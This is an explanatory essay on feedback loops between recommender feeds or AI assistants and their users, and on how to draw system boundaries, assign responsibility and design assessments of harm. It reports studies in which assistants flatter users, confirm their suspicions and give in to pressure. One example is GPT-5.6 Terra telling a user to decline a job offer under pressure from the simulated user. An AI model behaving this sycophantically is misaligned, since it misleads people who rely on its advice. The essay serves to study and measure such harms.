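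When users' beliefs were at risk, the assistant more often confirmed what they already suspected than invented something false. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and this escalated in most of the groups of conversations the researchers examined. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the fastest loop, the one within a conversation, can produce this pattern without retraining.

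Among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer so that developers can use its scores in training. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. A company that trains on user ratings or on these scores might therefore reward some disempowering behaviour.

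In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have come to trust assistants more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model.

They also worked from single transcripts, so they couldn't follow the woman from May to July or see what she did after she closed the app. This probably makes their figures for harm that had already occurred too low, because many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the assistant.

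### Is an assistant's loop tighter than a feed's?

Li and colleagues suggest that conversation may link observing, adapting to and influencing users more closely than a feed does. They call this "feedback-loop tightening" and present it as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, not a measured difference in effects.

They base it on four features of assistants. A feed ranks videos that already exist, but an assistant can write an answer to the objection the woman has just raised. She can tell the assistant why she disliked a suggestion, while a feed has to infer the reason from a skipped video. An assistant with memory can carry an assumption from one session to the next. Because she may use the same assistant for work, shopping and family trouble, what it infers in one area can affect its advice in another.

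In the one-user equation, a tighter loop could mean a higher $k$, which can turn a fading interest into a growing one. But the hypothesis doesn't include a value of $k$ for feeds or assistants, so we can't tell from it whether this would happen to a real person.

Feeds may also have tighter feedback loops in some ways, since a video app can record a reaction every few seconds, while an assistant's user may write to it only a few times a day. A tight loop can also correct mistakes sooner. If the woman says she has changed her mind about her sister, the assistant can respond in its next reply. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant that learned faster held its user back less.

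The evidence doesn't settle whether memory makes an assistant change its users more. OpenAI saw cases in which memory worsened the effects of sycophancy, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study changed even though the system had no memory. A direct test would randomly turn memory on for some users and off for others, keep the model the same, and record the assistant's replies and the users' views for several months. To compare assistants with feeds, researchers would also need a group that received similar material in a feed.

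### Do distressed people seek out assistants?

A company could say that its assistant attracts unhappy people rather than making people unhappy. This is a serious objection to any study that only compares heavy users with light ones. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks. They might have withdrawn from other people as their use grew, or turned to chatbots because they had few people to talk to.

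Following the same people over time only partly solves this. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and shared more about themselves, as we would expect if engagement reinforced itself.

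Intensive use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. It had a small indirect link, because those users tended to remain intensive users, and continued intensive use was associated with lower well-being. People who continued to use it intensively also tended to spend less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for much of the association between continued use and lower well-being.

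Zhang and colleagues took earlier well-being into account, but they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone whose relationship had ended a few months before that survey might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to the chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of it. They also observed only the human side of the feedback loop, because they collected users' reports but did not record how the chatbots' replies changed.

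Random assignment rules out self-selection only as an explanation for the effects of what researchers assign. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the style of reply, so self-selection can't explain the differences between their groups. They show that a sycophantic assistant has different effects from a less sycophantic one, but not that people would be better off with no assistant.

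In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial that assigned how people interacted with a chatbot and the type of conversation they had, but not how much they used it. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less. But every group had a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. According to Li and colleagues, an updated report on the trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the selection objection applies to that association too.

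Assistants can also help people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) compared chatbot users with a control group over seven days and reported that the chatbot reduced loneliness. Li and colleagues describe these reductions as momentary. A chatbot could have this effect and still harm users over a year, but the trial is direct evidence against assuming that every lonely person who turns to a chatbot will become lonelier.

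Trials with paid volunteers miss some of what happens in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their participants a schedule and a list of topics. Someone who opens an assistant at night because she has nobody else to talk to may react differently. Researchers could study people like her by recruiting users who already rely on an assistant and randomly varying how it replies or whether it remembers them. Because all of them would have already sought out an assistant, that choice couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

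The feedback loop may also depend on who chooses to use the assistant. If distressed people are more likely to use it and to reward it for agreeing with them, their ratings can help train the next version, which the company then gives to everyone. Krueger and colleagues' term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers such cases. A company that knows it attracts distressed people also has more reason to foresee that flattery will hurt some of them.

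## Should the user count as part of the system being judged?

If distressed people seek out an assistant and their ratings help train its next version, anyone judging the assistant has to decide what to examine. They could examine only the model or the deployed system, and treat users as part of its surroundings. They could also draw a wider boundary that includes the users, and perhaps the company and the people who make the content.

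Counting the user as part of the system can change the verdict. An examiner who looks only at the video app's model will find that it predicts quite accurately what the woman watches, but will miss that her feed and her taste strengthened each other for months before she fell ill.

Including the woman in the examination doesn't mean accusing her. A doctor who investigates a bad reaction to a drug studies the patient as well as the drug, and this isn't a criticism of the patient.

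### The case for a wide boundary

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a feed or an assistant harms someone depends partly on how that person responds to it.
2. Her response isn't a property of the model, and it can change as she uses the system.
3. To judge whether something is harmful, we have to examine what the harm depends on.
4. We therefore have to examine the system and its users together.

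For feeds, the first premise rests on Stray and colleagues' point that the algorithm sets only one of the three links. They add that users and creators adjust whenever a company changes the recommender. If the app began to demote diet videos, for example, some creators might relabel theirs as fitness videos, and a test that used the old videos would not detect the relabeling.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) define the framing trap as failing to model the whole system over which a social standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. Examiners can fall into it by leaving people out. In their example, software scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, but a judge decides whether to detain the defendant.

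Suppose the software recommends detention for 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. The judge always follows it for the first group but releases a third of the people it flags in the second. The court then detains 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, although the software treated them equally. A feed can have the same problem. A company could guarantee that no more than a fifth of the videos it recommends are about dieting, but a viewer who opened only those would still watch only dieting videos.

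Adding a fixed description of the judge wouldn't be enough. Selbst and colleagues also describe a "ripple effect trap", in which a new technology changes the people around it. After seeing the scores every day, a judge may start to defer to them or resist them.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Engineers who work on system safety have long drawn the boundary of a system widely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from their field to AI, including that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, and that a component's record in one setting may be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. For example, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

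*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla's engineers hadn't designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

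In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her conduct was the probable cause, but that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed. Dobbe connects this with a principle of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, that an operator's error is a product of the environment where it occurs.

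The woman's habit of finishing diet videos also formed in an environment someone else designed. She has a stronger case for leniency than the test driver because it wasn't her job to watch for danger.

Dobbe also sets out four conditions for controlling a process safely. If we treat the feed as the controller and the woman as part of the process it affects, we can check them one by one:

- **Goal:** the controller has objectives and safety limits. The app aims for watch time and has no limit on diet videos.
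- **Action:** the controller can affect the process. The app can, since it chooses what she sees.
- **Observation:** the controller can tell what state the process is in. The app records what she watches, but not whether she is eating.
- **Model:** the controller contains a model of the process. The app predicts her clicks, but has no representation of how its videos change her.

The app can therefore affect her without the information or limits it would need to do so safely. An examiner who looked only at prediction errors would miss this, since the predictions may all be right.

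### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue for judging a wider system than the model alone when people misuse AI. A phishing email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is near and a request to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the language model writing the email is never given. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

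This argument applies only partly to feeds. Like the email, a diet video may help one person and harm another. But a recommender has months of viewing history to work with, whereas the model that writes the email has only a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that it is much easier to detect misuse across an account with hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives.

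They think their claim applies less strongly to problems other than misuse, and they accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Giving the woman bad advice about her sister is closer to that exception than to phishing.

### Where would a wide boundary stop?

If the boundary includes the woman, it could also include her friends, the magazines she reads and the fashion industry. Selbst and colleagues accept that including everything would lose the benefits of abstraction, which makes a problem manageable by leaving things out. They suggest including at least one technical and one social element, and being clear about which parts are in focus. This keeps the task feasible, but an examiner still has to decide which social element to include.

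Dobbe offers a more useful rule, which is to include in the system the accident-related conditions that the designers have some control over. The company controls what fills the woman's feed, how fast the feed adapts and whether the app ever asks her how she is, but not what her friends send her.

Engineers define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident when combined with worst-case conditions in its environment. A feed that shows little except extreme dieting for weeks is a hazard in this sense, because some viewers are easily influenced. The company doesn't control how susceptible a viewer is, but it can remove the hazard without knowing which viewers are susceptible.

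No company could meet this standard if it were applied literally, because almost any subject could harm some viewer, and removing every state that might do so would leave little to show. Somebody still has to decide which worst cases are worth planning for.

It is hard to say whether the woman's viewing history should count as part of the user or part of the app. It records what she did, so it looks like a fact about her, but the app chose the videos she could respond to. An examiner who counts her April history as part of the user leaves some of the app's own influence out of the system being judged. The YouTube study that used bots did this with the histories it copied. An assistant's stored notes pose the same problem, because they are about the user but the assistant wrote them.

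### The case for a narrow boundary

One argument for judging the model alone is that examiners can run controlled tests on it. They can run a model a thousand times on the same input, change one thing, run it again and compare the results with last year's version, but they can't do that with a country's teenagers. If no test could ever show whether the model and its users together were safe, examiners who counted users as part of the system could not reach a verdict.

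Developers of general-purpose models have little choice but to assess the model on its own, since they can't list every product it will end up in. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety means assessing a product where people use it. A humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a care home than in a factory.

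Their experience suggests that assessing a component before it is built into a product is harder than it looks. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor for each wheel, motors for the rear wheels only, or one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel. Engineers who assess the motor by itself have to consider all these arrangements, which is more complicated than assessing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

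Safety engineers also look for common causes, which are single faults that make several systems fail together. If a hundred products run on one language model, a flaw in that model could appear in all of them. An examiner who studied each product with its own users might see a hundred unrelated problems, which is a good reason to examine the model separately.

Dispositions that persist across contexts also support the narrow boundary. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, but the fragility belongs to the glass rather than to the floor. A tendency to flatter may similarly belong to a model. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested on forum posts often took the poster's side, though no user had spent weeks training them to do so.

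O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in a *Jural Networks* post called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", arguing that we can sometimes make AI safer by intervening directly on the model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is a good example, since restoring the old version reduced the flattery without changing the users.

This supports a conclusion about where to intervene, not about what caused the harm. Aspirin can cure a headache caused by a bad night's sleep. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that work on models is useful, so they disagree with O'Keefe less than it appears from the two titles.

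In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor first listed nonconsensual intimate images as content that a model could refuse because it is bad in itself. They withdrew the example because a model can't know whether the person pictured agreed. Many developers still make their models refuse all nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this tradeoff worthwhile. Whether to act on the model therefore depends partly on how much harmless use a blanket rule would block. Training an assistant not to flatter anyone would block little of value, but removing every diet video would affect many people whom the videos don't harm.

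Kroll and colleagues point out the limit of the narrow argument. Properties that engineers can test in a model, such as its performance on a safety benchmark, are necessary for responsible design, but they don't establish that the deployed system is safe.

### If everyone is included, who is responsible?

The main objection to the wide boundary is that it spreads responsibility until nobody has any. Cooper and colleagues revisit a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum that identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems:

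- **Many hands:** so many people contribute that it is hard to say who is responsible.
- **Bugs:** developers treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service.

Counting the user as part of the system seems to risk spreading responsibility too thinly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats Nissenbaum's worry for autonomous AI agents, warning that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) mentions a related "problem of many things", which arises because AI systems also combine many interacting technologies.

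*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes how this can happen inside a company. Engineers may think they are responsible for the product's quality, and managers may think they are responsible for its revenue, which can leave nobody responsible for its wider effects. At the diet app, each party could defend itself with a statement that might be true. The ranking team could say that it only predicts what people will watch, the product team that it only sets a target, the creators that they make what people like, and the company that the woman chose to watch.

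But a narrow boundary can obscure who is responsible too. If the examiner blames the model, the people who chose its target are overlooked, and the model becomes what Nissenbaum calls a scapegoat. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe safety is a property of models partly because that would be convenient, since companies would be liable only if a model failed its safety guarantee. The convenience of such a clear rule is not evidence that the belief is true.

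A company that points only to its users' choices also misuses the boundary, because it draws a narrow one around the user instead of a wide one that includes the product. Kroll and colleagues recall that before Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the car industry preferred to blame crashes on reckless driving, along with road design and traffic enforcement, which left out the car itself.

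Some supporters of system safety seem to play down responsibility. Leveson teaches that blame is the enemy of safety, because investigators who look for a culprit stop trying to understand what happened. Dobbe replies that people sometimes misread the field as a way to shift accountability from humans to systems, although it has helped to structure individual responsibility in aviation and healthcare. Leveson's lesson is most persuasive for staff who would hide mistakes if they feared punishment, and it gives no reason to excuse a company from its duty to fix its feed.

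A more radical position is that nobody can be responsible for machines that learn, because nobody can predict what they will do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) attributes this view to "fatalists" and goes further, claiming to prove that accountability is impossible in groups of humans and AI agents that meet certain formal conditions. To apply the proof to a feed, one would first have to show that the feed meets those conditions. A company doesn't need to predict each recommendation to know that its ranking favours watch time, and it can change that ranking.

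### Explaining widely and assigning duties narrowly

The many-hands objection assumes that everyone who appears in the explanation must share responsibility, but we can reject that assumption. Engineers who design a heating system have to know how quickly the room loses heat, so they study the room too, but keeping it warm is still the heating system's job.

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) applies this thinking to AI. It treats the coupling between humans and algorithms as the relevant system, but leaves final authority over important decisions with governance bodies. In its worked example, a city government recommends civic information to residents. The analysis covers residents whose attention narrows and community groups that lose visibility because few people click on their posts. The remedies are all actions the city can take, such as requiring more varied content and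 reviewing its use of engagement as a target.

Someone can also be accountable for harm they didn't directly cause. Cooper and colleagues say that an account of accountability must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party may be someone with the money to pay for the harm, the ability to explain it or a senior position. A company could therefore owe the woman an explanation even though her own choices were among the causes.

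Duties could then fall on whoever can foresee the loop's effects and change it. Stray and colleagues observe that a company can change the algorithm's link fairly easily, while the other two links depend on psychology and society. Their analysis counts against blaming the recommender alone, but it also shows that the company is best able to intervene. They note that newspapers and cable news have slower versions of the same loop, since editors adjust their coverage to chase ratings. We still hold editors responsible for what they publish, even though their readers' tastes influenced it.

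At the other extreme, the woman could have stopped watching but could foresee very little. Creators could have made milder videos, but none of them controlled how many videos like theirs she saw in a week.

Assigning duties this way is difficult because foresight and control may belong to different companies. One firm might train a language model, and another might add a memory and sell the result as a companion. The second firm sees the users, but only the first can retrain the model, and it doesn't see them. This example supports McDermid and colleagues' argument that better traceability between upstream and downstream work is fundamental to allocating responsibility.

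A rule based on foresight can also reward companies for not looking for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that tests thoroughly for misuse may discover a danger it can't prevent, and would then have to admit that it released the model knowing about it. The diet app's owner could avoid studying its viewers for the same reason, so companies should have a duty to investigate as well as a duty to act on what they foresee.

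### A model that flatters every user

Suppose an assistant takes the user's side in almost every dispute, whoever the user is and whether or not it has a memory. Differences between users then explain almost none of the flattery. An examiner can detect the flattery without studying any particular user, and the developers can remove it without waiting for users to change.

The system being judged still has to include more than the model's weights. Ibrahim and colleagues produced both flattering and challenging assistants from one underlying model, so a flattering assistant may need different instructions rather than different weights.

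It goes too far to conclude from the narrow argument that the model alone harms people. The same kind of praise that leads the woman to stop speaking to her sister might give a nervous singer confidence. The model's behaviour also can't explain where the flattery came from. If users' ratings produced it, a replacement trained on similar ratings may flatter people too.

The wide argument can help explain where the flattery came from and who suffers from it. The company would take the argument too far if it claimed that it couldn't call flattery a defect until it had studied every kind of user. That users rewarded the flattery is also a weak reason to say they share the fault, because each of them rated only a few replies and couldn't see what the ratings would do when the company combined them.

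### A feed that harms only some users

Suppose a feed harms only viewers who, like the woman, once finished a run of weight-loss videos. The same model shows football to football fans and recipes to cooks without harming them. If a million people use the app and 10,000 of them have this history, the feed might make 200 of those 10,000 ill. The average risk across all users would then be one in 5,000, while the risk for viewers with the history would be one in 50.

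The argument for the wide boundary is strongest here. Nothing in the model marks this history as dangerous, so an examiner can learn of the danger only from what happens to people. A defender of the narrow boundary could reply that the feed does have a disposition to fill the screen with diet videos whenever it receives such a history, and that an examiner could enter the history and watch this happen. That is correct, and it makes the model worth testing once somebody knows which history to try. But the test would show only how the feed responds to clicks, not how it affects the viewer.

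The company would take the wide argument too far if it concluded that nothing is wrong with its product because the harm also required a certain kind of viewer. A food manufacturer can't change who is allergic to peanuts, but we still expect it to label its products. The company may be able to do better than a label, since it could limit diet videos for viewers with the dangerous history without changing anyone else's feed.

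The company may have had no way to see this pattern before the first illnesses. Once its own data or a reasonable study would have revealed the pattern, the rarity of such viewers would be a poor excuse for not acting.

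## What should an assessment examine?

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether the diet app makes people ill. She could inspect individual videos, test the model, follow one viewer for a year, compare viewers with different versions of the feed, or compare whole towns. Her choice of what to score, the unit of assessment, determines which harms she can find.

| Unit | What it can detect | What it misses | Data it needs | A harm it suits |
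|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | A video or reply that is dangerous by itself | Patterns made up of acceptable items | The output and a rule for judging it | Instructions for a dangerous fast |
| Model | Tendencies that recur across many inputs | What people do afterwards | Many test inputs, run repeatedly | Flattery of nearly every user |
| User trajectory | Narrowing or escalation over months | What would have happened without the system | Dated records and repeated interviews with the user | Growing reliance on an assistant instead of family |
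| User-system pair | How a certain kind of person fares with one version compared with another | Effects on other people | Random assignment and outcomes measured outside the app | Illness among viewers who finished a run of weight-loss videos |
| Population with its creators | Effects that spread between users, and changes in what creators make | Which exchange harmed which person | Whole groups with different versions, and creators' records | A growing supply of extreme diet videos |

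A trajectory could show that the woman's feed narrowed before her taste changed, but not that she would have stayed well with another feed. Studying user-system pairs adds a comparison between feeds.

Testing people and an AI system together can also reveal results that neither would produce alone. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing people alone, the system alone and the two together. Their aim is to measure how much more harm a malicious person could do with a model than with ordinary tools, but the same design can be used to study advice. Suppose 100 users each think over a quarrel by themselves, and 50 decide that the other person was unfair. The assistant, given neutral accounts of the same quarrels, judges the other person unfair in 40. After talking to the assistant, 70 users think the other person was unfair, which an examiner who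 had tested only the users or only the assistant would not have expected.

### What existing measures cover

Most published measures of AI ethics assess the model or its output. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3 per cent assessed the model, 42.6 per cent the output, 25.4 per cent the interaction between user and output, and 16.2 per cent the data or other input. The percentages total more than 100 because a measure could count under more than one component.

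Few of these user-focused measures track how people change. Many record how much users say they trust a system or feel in control of it. Others record how often users accept its suggestions, which is hard to interpret. Someone who accepts nine suggestions in ten may rely on the system too much or may just be getting good suggestions.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Apart from some work on energy use and emissions, no paper they reviewed discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a company could often report a score without anyone knowing whether it was acceptable.

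The main search covered papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, before most of today's assistants. The proportions have probably changed since then.

### When every output is acceptable

Li and colleagues, who compared assistants with social media, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They think this happens when assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Trajectory neglect leads people to conclude that a system is safe for sustained use because reviewers found nothing unacceptable in a sample of its outputs. That conclusion is just as weak if the reviewers sampled long conversations but judged only the final answers.

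Suppose the woman tells her assistant about 20 quarrels with her sister, and a fair adviser would be equally likely to take either side in each. The assistant takes her side every time. Any one of these replies would look reasonable to a reviewer, but a fair adviser would take her side in all 20 about once in a million times. The reviewer can see the problem only by reading the replies together.

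An examiner could find this bias faster by giving the model 20 invented quarrels. That test would miss a bias that comes from the woman's history, such as a stored note that her sister is unsupportive, and it couldn't show whether she had stopped phoning her sister. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which users reveal things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and whether users disagree with the assistant. They also want companies to report which configuration they tested.

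Long use is not necessarily harmful, because people also learn by repetition and good advice is supposed to change them. The examiner therefore has to specify which change would be bad before looking for it.

### The same advice for different people

Even a single output can be hard to judge without knowing who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. A language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first knowing nothing about the user and then with a user profile written by someone who worked in healthcare or finance. When the profile described a highly vulnerable user, such as someone poor, ill and isolated, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

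Real users often say something about themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the questions and collected new answers. For the most vulnerable users, the rating rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating given without a profile. The researchers tested both the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, and the ratings did not differ significantly between them.

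The researchers didn't check the language model's ratings against those of human experts, and the model may rate almost any advice lower after reading about a user's misfortunes. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, although ratings fell for both topics and all three models tested. The study also looked only at single answers to people whose circumstances stayed fixed. It is good evidence that examiners should rate advice for particular kinds of user, but it doesn't show how advice changes those users.

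*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that auditors should examine harm as users interact with the system. Cha objects to three common assumptions: that auditors can define harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group agree on what harms them, and that people's views of what harms them stay the same. For example, someone may at first appreciate food recommendations based on their culture and later find them stereotyped. An auditor who tested an assistant without memory, or asked the user only once, would miss this change.

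Cha would let users mark a harmful moment as it happens, explain it if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions written by people with similar experiences. Cha prefers this to having the assistant learn each person's limits from their reactions, because that would place the most work on people whose views differ most from the assistant's defaults. They would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves.

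Such reports could reveal problems that no examiner had thought of, but Cha's argument covers only harms that people can recognise and report. In June the woman likes her diet videos and would report nothing, so an examiner would also need other evidence, such as the results of a medical examination.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users are a cheaper way to study conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used them to test ten models on 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. For every metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second language model played the user for up to six turns and pressed the assistant at set points, for instance by demanding a direct answer. A third judged whether the behaviour being tested occurred in each of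 the resulting 48,540 conversations.

The models passed 68.7 per cent of the positive tests, which required them to show a desirable behaviour, and 53.1 per cent of the negative tests, which required them to avoid an undesirable one. They did worst on learning, where they passed only 16.3 per cent of the negative tests, often because they did students' work for them. Scores varied more between models on the negative tests (from 29.8 to 68.4 per cent) than on the positive ones (from 59.2 to 75.1 per cent).

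In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user weigh a job offer, then gave in to pressure and told the user to turn it down. When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain and went back to discussing the tradeoffs. A reviewer who read only the final reply would have missed the failure.

These rates don't measure how often assistants behave badly in ordinary use. The research team's own reviewers rated the pressure from the simulated user as significant or extreme in 70.9 per cent of the conversations they sampled. We also can't conclude from the gap between 68.7 and 53.1 that avoiding harm is harder than helping, because the positive and negative metrics test different behaviours.

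The researchers asked 19 outside experts to review conversations for 18 of the metrics. The automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of cases. On the four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44.4 to 73.3 per cent of the time, so some behaviours are hard even for experts to identify. The experts considered the example conversations adequate tests in 20 of 33 assessments. No model passed any test in one group of negative metrics, about intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they need to check the scoring before blaming the models.

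The language models that served as judge and simulated user, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were also among the ten tested and came second and third on the positive metrics. Their high scores may reflect their quality, but repeating the test with a judge and a simulator from outside the ten would make the ranking more convincing.

The researchers say that ImpactBench measures behaviour that may affect people, not the effects themselves, and that it can't represent slower processes such as dependency or changes in belief. Longer simulated conversations wouldn't fully solve this. Simulated users can help an examiner estimate $k$ in the one-user equation, the strength of the system's response to a person's taste, because the real system is responding. They can't reveal $m$, the person's susceptibility, because a language model makes up their reactions, such as when a simulated woman says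 after six turns that she no longer trusts her sister.

Carroll and colleagues' pre-deployment estimates have a firmer basis because they are based on a user model fitted to real records, but they still depend on an assumed link between preferences and choices. Simulated users can therefore help examiners find behaviour worth investigating, but examiners need to study real people to find out whether that behaviour harms anyone.

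### A plan for one suspected harm

If the examiner suspects that the app's feed gives some viewers an eating disorder after they finish a run of weight-loss videos, she could test this with the company's cooperation.

She measures whether viewers develop an eating disorder, as diagnosed by clinicians who don't know which feed each viewer had. Watch time would not be a substitute for these diagnoses. She also asks viewers every month, outside the app, how much they want to lose weight, to see whether their wishes changed before they became ill.

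Her baseline is the same feed with diet videos limited to one in ten. The company could realistically adopt this limit, whereas a chronological feed would change many other things. Both groups use the same trained model, so any difference between them comes from the limit, which is a business rule. To test the effect of the feed's adaptation to clicks, she would add a third group whose feed stopped adapting on the day they joined.

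She recruits adults who have just finished their first five weight-loss videos, because the experiment with X's algorithm suggests that limiting the videos later might not undo the feed's effects. She follows them for a year because the woman started watching in January and didn't become ill until autumn.

She can calculate how many viewers she needs from the invented rates used earlier, 3 per cent ill on the current feed and 1 per cent with the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That requires about 1,270 viewers in each group. Recruiting only people with this viewing history makes the trial feasible. If she recruited from all users, only one in 100 had this history and nobody else fell ill, she would need about 130,000 in each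 group.

She should also decide in advance what result would count as reassuring. Suppose 2 per cent of both groups fall ill. With 1,270 viewers in each group, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, so she can rule out a difference of two points but not one of half a point, which would mean 50 extra illnesses per 10,000 viewers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a formal test of whether any effect is small enough to be acceptable, instead of treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety.

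Finally, she needs a stopping rule. An independent committee looks at the results after three, six and nine months. If the limit is clearly preventing illness, the committee ends the trial and the company applies the limit to everyone. The committee can't use the usual 5 per cent significance threshold at every look, because four looks, including the final one, would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 13 per cent. At the early looks, it could require a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 trials, which would leave the final test almost unchanged. A committee that worries more about missed illness could choose a looser threshold, if it does so before the trial begins. Anyone who becomes ill gets treatment and leaves their assigned feed at once, whatever the overall results.

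### Effects that spread between users

The examiner still has to choose whether to randomise individuals or groups, because friends on the current feed may send diet videos to a viewer with the limit. Suppose the limit reduces a viewer's risk from 3 to 1 per cent when her friends have it too, but only to 2 per cent when they don't. A trial that randomised individuals could then show only half the benefit of giving everyone the limit.

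In cluster randomisation, the examiner randomly assigns one feed to each group of users, such as a town or a set of accounts with few links outside it. Most of a viewer's friends then have the same feed as she does.

The disadvantage is that people in the same group tend to be alike, so each additional person provides less new information. If each group contains $n$ participants and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the examiner has to multiply her sample by

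$$1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

With 50 participants per group and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so she would need about 5,000 participants in 100 groups instead of about 2,540 individuals. With a correlation of 0.1, she would need about 15,000 in 300 groups. If only one user in 100 qualifies, each group of 50 participants comes from about 5,000 users, all of whom must have the same feed. The smaller trial would therefore change or hold constant the feeds of half a million people.

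Towns assigned to different feeds would still share training data and creators. The company could separate the data by training a copy of the model for each version of the feed, using only data from people who have that version. To see whether creators would make fewer extreme diet videos, the examiner might have to change the feed for an entire language or country. There are too few languages and countries for a precise comparison, so evidence about creators will usually be weaker than evidence about viewers.

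### The costs of a wider assessment

Following people for months requires sensitive records, and this plan also needs their medical information. Li and colleagues warn that concern about trajectories must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little as possible, asking for consent and keeping records for a limited time. Asking for consent has a drawback, because the people who refuse may be the ones most at risk.

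A year-long trial also delays decisions, and the company may replace the model before the trial ends. If there is already good reason to think the limit prevents illness, withholding it for a year would be wrong. The company could instead introduce the limit town by town in random order and compare towns that have it with towns still waiting.

To reduce delay and expense, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to results with people. Developers could then predict the results for a new version and run another trial only as a spot check or when the predicted risk passed a set limit. That could make thousands of clinical interviews unnecessary, but it requires the kind of link between measurements and harm that Rismani and colleagues looked for and didn't find. A link established for one model might also not hold for the next, especially if developers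 had trained the new model to score well on the benchmark.

Wider assessments are also harder to compare. Researchers can score ten models on the same 809 metrics, but two trials with people will differ in their participants, country and year. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, offer a standard card on which researchers record what they evaluated, how, with whom, over what period and how they checked the evaluation itself. The card can't make two trials equivalent, but it would let a reader see, for example, that one tested a model with experts for an hour and the other followed teenagers for six months.

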